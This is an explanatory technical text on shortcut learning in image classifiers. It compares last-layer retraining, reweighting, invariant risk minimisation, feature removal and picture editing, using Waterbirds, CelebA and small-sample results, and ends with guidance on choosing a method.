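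Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses a fully trained network instead. The idea is that the network classifies most pictures by a shared rule, such as the background, but has to memorise the exceptions one by one, and that memorised answers should be more fragile. Kumar therefore blurs every training picture and flags those whose predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, the blur covered about a tenth of the picture's width, which removes fine detail but keeps the colours and overall layout.

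The test flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then retrained the network so that flagged and unflagged pictures of each class appeared equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. With the true group labels, it reached 85.8%.

Only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures were exceptions, because the common groups are so much larger. Kumar argues that false alarms do little harm, and the numbers for waterbirds support this. The test flagged 39 waterbirds on land and about 37 on water. Waterbirds on land would therefore make up about 13% of the pictures in retraining, compared with 1.2% in the original data and 25% if the true labels were used.

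This test takes little effort and the gain is large, but the result comes from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not try other amounts of blur. Blurring might also remove a shortcut that depends on fine texture, in which case the test would flag the ordinary pictures. Coat colour would survive the blur, but the test cannot find white dogs if the training data contain none.

### Retraining only the last layer

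A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

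| Birds on their usual background in training | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The last row corresponds to having no white dogs or black cats. That network was less accurate than guessing on its worst group, but it recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. The embedding contained information about the bird, but the final layer gave too much weight to the background.

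Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the embedding, discard the final layer and train a new one on a small set with the same number of pictures from each group. On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's 91.4%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets.

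The small balanced set has to contain the rare combinations, so in the pet example the team still has to collect white dogs and black cats, though perhaps far fewer than it would need to retrain the whole network.

The method also depends on what the embedding contains. Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks from scratch on images that paired an easy handwritten digit on top with a harder image below, which defined the class. When the two always matched in training, the networks used only the digit. A new final layer could still recover the lower image if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did so poorly if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Pretraining is most useful in such cases, because it can supply a feature that the training data gave the network little reason to learn. Uselis and colleagues found, though, that even pretrained networks do better when they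 are trained on more combinations.

Gourabathina and colleagues try to correct the final layer without a balanced set. They hold back a fifth of the training data and give each picture in it a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and γ is a positive constant. Pictures that the network handles badly therefore count most. They then find the k directions in the embedding along which the weighted pictures vary most, and correct the logits only along those directions:

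new logits = old logits + AᵀVᵀh

Here h is the embedding, V contains the k directions, and A is a small matrix that the method learns.

With no group labels for training or tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA. Correcting the whole final layer with the same weights reached 82.0% on Waterbirds, so restricting the correction helps. The method had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets, although its gain on one set of hospital records, from 93.3% to 94.2%, was within the variation between runs. When every relevant group was known, some older methods did better, and the best reached 89.4% on CelebA, compared with 85.0% for this method.

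These results are impressive for data that contains exceptions to the shortcut. In a dataset of only dark dogs and light cats, however, the pictures with low p would be those with awkward angles or half-hidden animals. Errors on these pictures would not necessarily reveal the model's reliance on colour, so the correction could leave the shortcut in place.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Sometimes the data come from several sources, such as hospitals or websites, and a shortcut is more reliable in some than in others. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses these differences to search for an embedding on which the same final layer works best for every source, or environment.

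In Colored MNIST, the best classifier based on colour would be 90% confident in one half of the training data and 80% confident in the other, so no single final layer suits both. Shape is equally reliable in each half, so a classifier based on shape can use the same final layer for both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reported in 2019 that its method learned to use the digit's shape and generalised better than ordinary training when the link between colour and label was reversed.

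Later results for IRM were mixed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that the original proof for the practical version covers a specialised family of linear problems with enough environments that differ sufficiently from one another. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried two ways of dividing another coloured digit dataset into environments, and IRM did no better than ordinary training with either. IRM's settings also need care. The original experiment used a penalty weight of about 91,000, found by a random search over 50 trials, according to *Fishr* (2021). In Gourabathina and colleagues' comparison, IRM lowered worst-group accuracy on one set of intensive care records from 72.1% to 64.7%, with large differences between runs.

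IRM cannot help with the original dogs and cats. If every source contains only dark dogs and light cats, the colour rule is perfect in all of them and passes the test. For colour to predict species better in some sources than in others, at least one source must contain a white dog or a black cat.

### Removing the feature

A model cannot use a feature it never receives. On the digits where IRM failed, a classifier given only greyscale images worked perfectly. Greyscale would not be enough for the pets, because a white dog is still light and a black cat still dark. The team would have to recolour the animals at random, or change their brightness. In the two-feature example, giving each picture a random colour of +3 or −3 produces all four combinations and weights of (0, 1).

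Recolouring pictures creates new examples, but what they teach the classifier comes from the team's own assumptions. A recoloured dog keeps its label because the team has decided that colour doesn't matter, and the classifier learns this whether or not it is true. Chen and colleagues' classifier labelled striped tabby cats as tigers. Removing the stripes might correct that error, but it would also take away evidence that the classifier needs to recognise tigers.

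Training a network to rely on shape instead of texture can substantially reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues compare a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures with one trained on copies whose textures had been replaced by those of paintings. When shape and texture suggested different classes, the first network classified by shape 21.4% of the time and the second 81.4%. But the second network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was only 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for the first. A network trained on both sets reached 74.6% accuracy but classified by shape only 34.7% of the time.

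The team can also remove colour from the embedding by estimating the direction that represents it and subtracting each picture's component along that direction. This requires at least one class with both colours. If all the dogs are dark and all the cats are light, the difference between dark and light pictures is (6, 2), which mixes colour with shape. Removing the component along that direction moves every training picture to (0, 0), so the classifier can no longer tell the dogs from the cats.

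An automatic editor can change the animal by mistake. If it turns one dark dog into a black cat but keeps the label "dog", shape no longer fits every label but colour does, so the maximum-margin weights become (1/3, 0). In one of Alavi's simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 pictures reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights made the classifier more tolerant of bad edits. Alavi also recommends checking a random sample of the edits before training.

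### How suppressing one shortcut can expose another

Real pictures usually contain several confounded features, and removing one can make some predictions worse. Suppose most dogs are dark and outdoors, and most cats are light and indoors. Colour and background each have a strength of 2, and shape has a strength of 1. The maximum-margin classifier weights each feature in proportion to its strength, so each contributes the square of its strength to the score, which is 4 for colour, 4 for background and 1 for shape. The contribution is negative if the feature matches the wrong class.

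| Dog | Score before | Score after randomising backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, outdoors | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Dark, indoors | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| White, outdoors | 1 − 4 + 4 = 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| White, indoors | 1 − 4 − 4 = −7 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

The classifier originally got white dogs outdoors right because the background cancelled the misleading colour, so it gets them wrong once the team randomises backgrounds. The lowest score still improves, from −7 to −3. Alavi proved that in this kind of model, suppressing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, even though it can harm particular groups. The team doesn't have to remove every shortcut, because the classifier gets every group right once shape contributes more than all the remaining shortcuts together.

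Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. One dataset used to study it is UrbanCars, where the task is to classify a car as an urban or a country model. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background and a second object each match the car's class in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, so both match in about 90%.

Alavi's formula predicted the direction of 99.4% of the accuracy changes in simulations with simple classifiers. Neural networks also showed the predicted pattern, including some trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four artificial shortcuts added. When Alavi edited only half of the training pictures in the simulations, 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the classifier kept some weight on the suppressed shortcuts. A team that removes a shortcut should therefore recheck the accuracy of every combination, including those that were fine before.

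### What happens with eight exceptions

Most of these methods succeeded on datasets with dozens or hundreds of exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five of them with far fewer. In their hardest setting, 98% of the pictures followed the correlation. The training set had 800 pictures, including eight from each of the two rare groups, and the validation set had two from each of those groups. The networks started from random weights.

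The first four tasks in the table used this setting. The network had to judge the brightness of a small square against a confounded background, and detect smiles with a confounded watermark, blond hair with confounded gender, and cancer in tissue images with a colour cast that depended on the hospital. The fifth task used a natural set of ovarian follicle images with at least 93 training pictures per group. "Projection" removes the shortcut's direction from the embedding, and "penalty" trains the network to respond less to it. "Edited pictures" refers to counterfactual knowledge distillation, which edits each picture until the network's answer changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited picture is added to the training data. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

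| Task | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiles | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

No method was reliable. Last-layer retraining barely helped on the squares but did best on the follicles, where it had many more pictures. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the layer on 32 pictures from the original training set, most of which the network had already memorised. This also put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage; Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using pictures the network has not seen.

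Edited pictures gave the best average across groups in six of the nine settings that Delzer and Bender tried. Of the five methods, only this one can work when both rare groups are empty. But the teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on a balanced version of the same data. Its training therefore included examples of the rare groups, which gave this method an advantage. The method is closer to adding data than to changing the model, since the teacher's answers supply the missing evidence.

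A group with two validation pictures can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing the best settings for the other methods was partly a matter of luck. These methods also needed group labels, which Delzer and Bender tried to obtain by clustering saliency maps. The clustering worked well for the squares but failed completely for blond hair. On the smiles, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one rare group belonged there.

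### Which change to choose

| Change | What it needs | What it repairs | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding data | Correctly labelled pictures of the missing combination | The lack of evidence | Collection, labelling and retraining | Gaps that nobody found, and shortcuts based on the new source |
| Reweighting | Some pictures in every group, and usually group labels | The imbalance between common and rare combinations | Careful tuning and often some average accuracy | Absent combinations and unlisted groups |
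| Removing a feature | Knowledge that the feature is a shortcut | Reliance on that feature, even for absent combinations | Accuracy wherever the feature was real evidence | Other shortcuts, which may then do more harm |
| Pretraining | A model trained on more varied pictures | Features missing from the embedding | Dependence on data that the team may be unable to inspect | A final layer that still prefers the shortcut |
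| Refusing to predict | A detector that flags the combination | Nothing, but it prevents some wrong answers | Lost answers or reviewers' time | Confident errors that the detector misses |

If a combination is missing from the data but can be obtained, the team should collect examples of it. A sensible first attempt is to take a pretrained network and retrain its last layer on a small balanced set, because this is quick and makes good use of a few pictures. If accuracy on new white dogs is still poor, the embedding probably lacks the right feature, and the team should retrain more of the network on more pictures.

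If the combination is rare, reweighting is worth trying. Group DRO and last-layer retraining both worked well on Waterbirds, whose smallest group has 56 training pictures, but were unreliable with only eight pictures. The networks in the eight-picture case also lacked pretraining, so these numbers don't give a clear minimum. Without group labels, Kumar's test or the restricted correction is a reasonable substitute. The team still needs enough labelled exceptions to tell whether either worked. If it has only a handful, collecting more is likely to help more than trying another training method.

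If the team cannot collect examples of a combination, it has to rely on assumptions. It can use a pretrained network and randomise the suspected feature, if experts are confident that the feature does not define the class. Edited pictures can then show whether the classifier still reacts to the feature, but not how accurate it is on real examples. The service should therefore refer these cases to a person when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. It also needs random checks, because the detector will miss some cases.
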